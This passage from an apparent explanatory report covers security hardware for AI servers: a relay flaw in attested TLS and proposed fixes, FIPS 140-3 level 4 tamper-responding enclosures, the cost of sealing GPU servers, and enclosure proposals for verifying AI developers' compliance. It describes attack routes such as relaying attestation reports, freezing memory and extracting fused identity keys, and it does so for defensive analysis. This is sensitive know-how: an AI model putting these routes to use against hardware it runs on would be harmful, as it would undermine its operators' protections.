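A better binding would include a value derived from the connection's shared secret. The fake server shares one secret with the client and another with the TEE, so the forwarded report wouldn't match. In *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sardar argues that a revised proposal for a standard still fails because its binding contains no shared secret. He recommends requesting the report after the handshake, when both sides already have the shared secret.

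The flaw is listed publicly as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI accepts in *TLS and TEEs* that its own software had the flaw, having tied the report to the server's public key but not to the session. Oina and Miladinovic later announced in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* a new design for Cocos AI that reaches what they call level 2 binding and formally mitigates the flaw. Sardar's September version of the draft sets a higher standard, level 3, which binds the report to the application's traffic. He doubts that attestation during the handshake can reach level 3 on its own.

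*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) is a reply from Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software. It agrees that the flaw is real but places it in the binding, not in the hardware root of trust, and recommends attesting first and supplying secrets afterwards. The distinction is correct, and a model owner can avoid the problem by encrypting the model key to a public key inside the report. A relay then receives only ciphertext, provided the private key stays in the TEE. Apple's devices encrypt requests to attested keys in a similar way.

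### Enclosures that erase their keys

A server can be listed or sealed and still contain an unnoticed interposer. Hardware security modules (HSMs) respond to an intrusion without an inspector having to find it first.

At level 4, the highest of the four security levels in FIPS 140-3, a module made of several chips must have an envelope that detects cutting, drilling, grinding or dissolving. A circuit must monitor the envelope continuously and immediately erase all unprotected secrets if someone breaches it. The circuit must work for as long as the module holds secrets, even when the module is unplugged, so it usually needs a battery. If the voltage or temperature leaves the normal range, the module must shut down or erase its secrets. Level 4 also requires protection against fault injection and multi-factor login for operators.

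IBM has sold several generations of plug-in HSMs certified at level 4 under the standard's predecessor, FIPS 140-2. In a typical design, a mesh of fine conductors surrounds the circuit board, and resin fills the gaps. A drill that breaks or bridges a conductor changes the mesh's electrical resistance, which triggers the erasure. The module only has to erase a small master key, because that key encrypts everything else. Temperature sensors matter because memory chips keep their contents longer when cold, so an attacker might freeze the module before cutting it open.

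Noor (2021), writing for the security company StrongKey, explains that buyers mostly choose level 4 where a data centre's protections don't apply. A confidential-computing customer who distrusts the data centre's operator can't rely on the operator's guards in place of a tamper-responding enclosure.

### The cost around accelerators

An HSM card uses at most a few tens of watts, and the heat can escape through its sealed case. One B200 GPU uses about 1,000 watts, and a server usually holds eight. Air cooling would require vents large enough for a tool to fit through. Liquid cooling needs smaller openings, but every pipe and cable still has to pass through the mesh without leaving a way in. The temperature sensors also have to distinguish an attack from a failed pump.

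The figures below are assumptions that illustrate how false alarms and repairs grow with the number of servers.

| For 10,000 sealed servers | Assumed rate per server | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | One in 50 years | 200 |
| Repairs inside the envelope | One in two years | 5,000 |

Each false alarm erases a server's keys and stops its work. If the server is part of a training run, the whole run may have to return to its last saved state. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms but make it easier for a careful attacker to go undetected.

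At these rates, repairs would be the greater burden, at about 14 a day. After each repair, a trusted person would have to inspect the server, seal it and give it new keys, much as Apple does for a new one. A service mode that let technicians open the case without erasing anything would take less work, but a dishonest technician could use it to fit an interposer. Designers can put fans and power supplies outside the envelope, where replacing them exposes no data, but memory and GPUs have to stay inside.

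When the enclosure cuts the power, it erases session keys, the CPU's memory keys and, after a short time, the plaintext in HBM, but not an identity key in a GPU's fuses. An attacker who opened the case would lose the data but could still extract that key and impersonate the GPU. To prevent this, the chip would have to keep part of its identity in memory that the enclosure can erase, or the maker would have to revoke the certificate of any server that raised an alarm. As with L.O.C.K., a saboteur could also trigger the erasure.

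### Proposals for accelerators

Apple already uses a tamper switch on servers that run AI models, but a switch on a sealed case is far simpler than a level 4 envelope. Apple does not claim level 4 certification for the case in its announcement.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne go further by proposing a secure enclosure for accelerators and an added processor that monitors how the owner uses them. The main purpose is to let AI developers prove that they follow agreed rules, so the enclosure would have to resist the accelerator's own owner. In 2025 the design had not been built.

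A smaller enclosure might cover only the CPU and its memory modules, including the DDR wires that TEE.fail and DDRop attacked. The GPUs would stay outside, where they would be easier to cool and replace, and PCIe traffic to them is already encrypted. Technicians would still have to break the enclosure to replace a failed memory module, and it would add no protection for the GPUs' identity keys.
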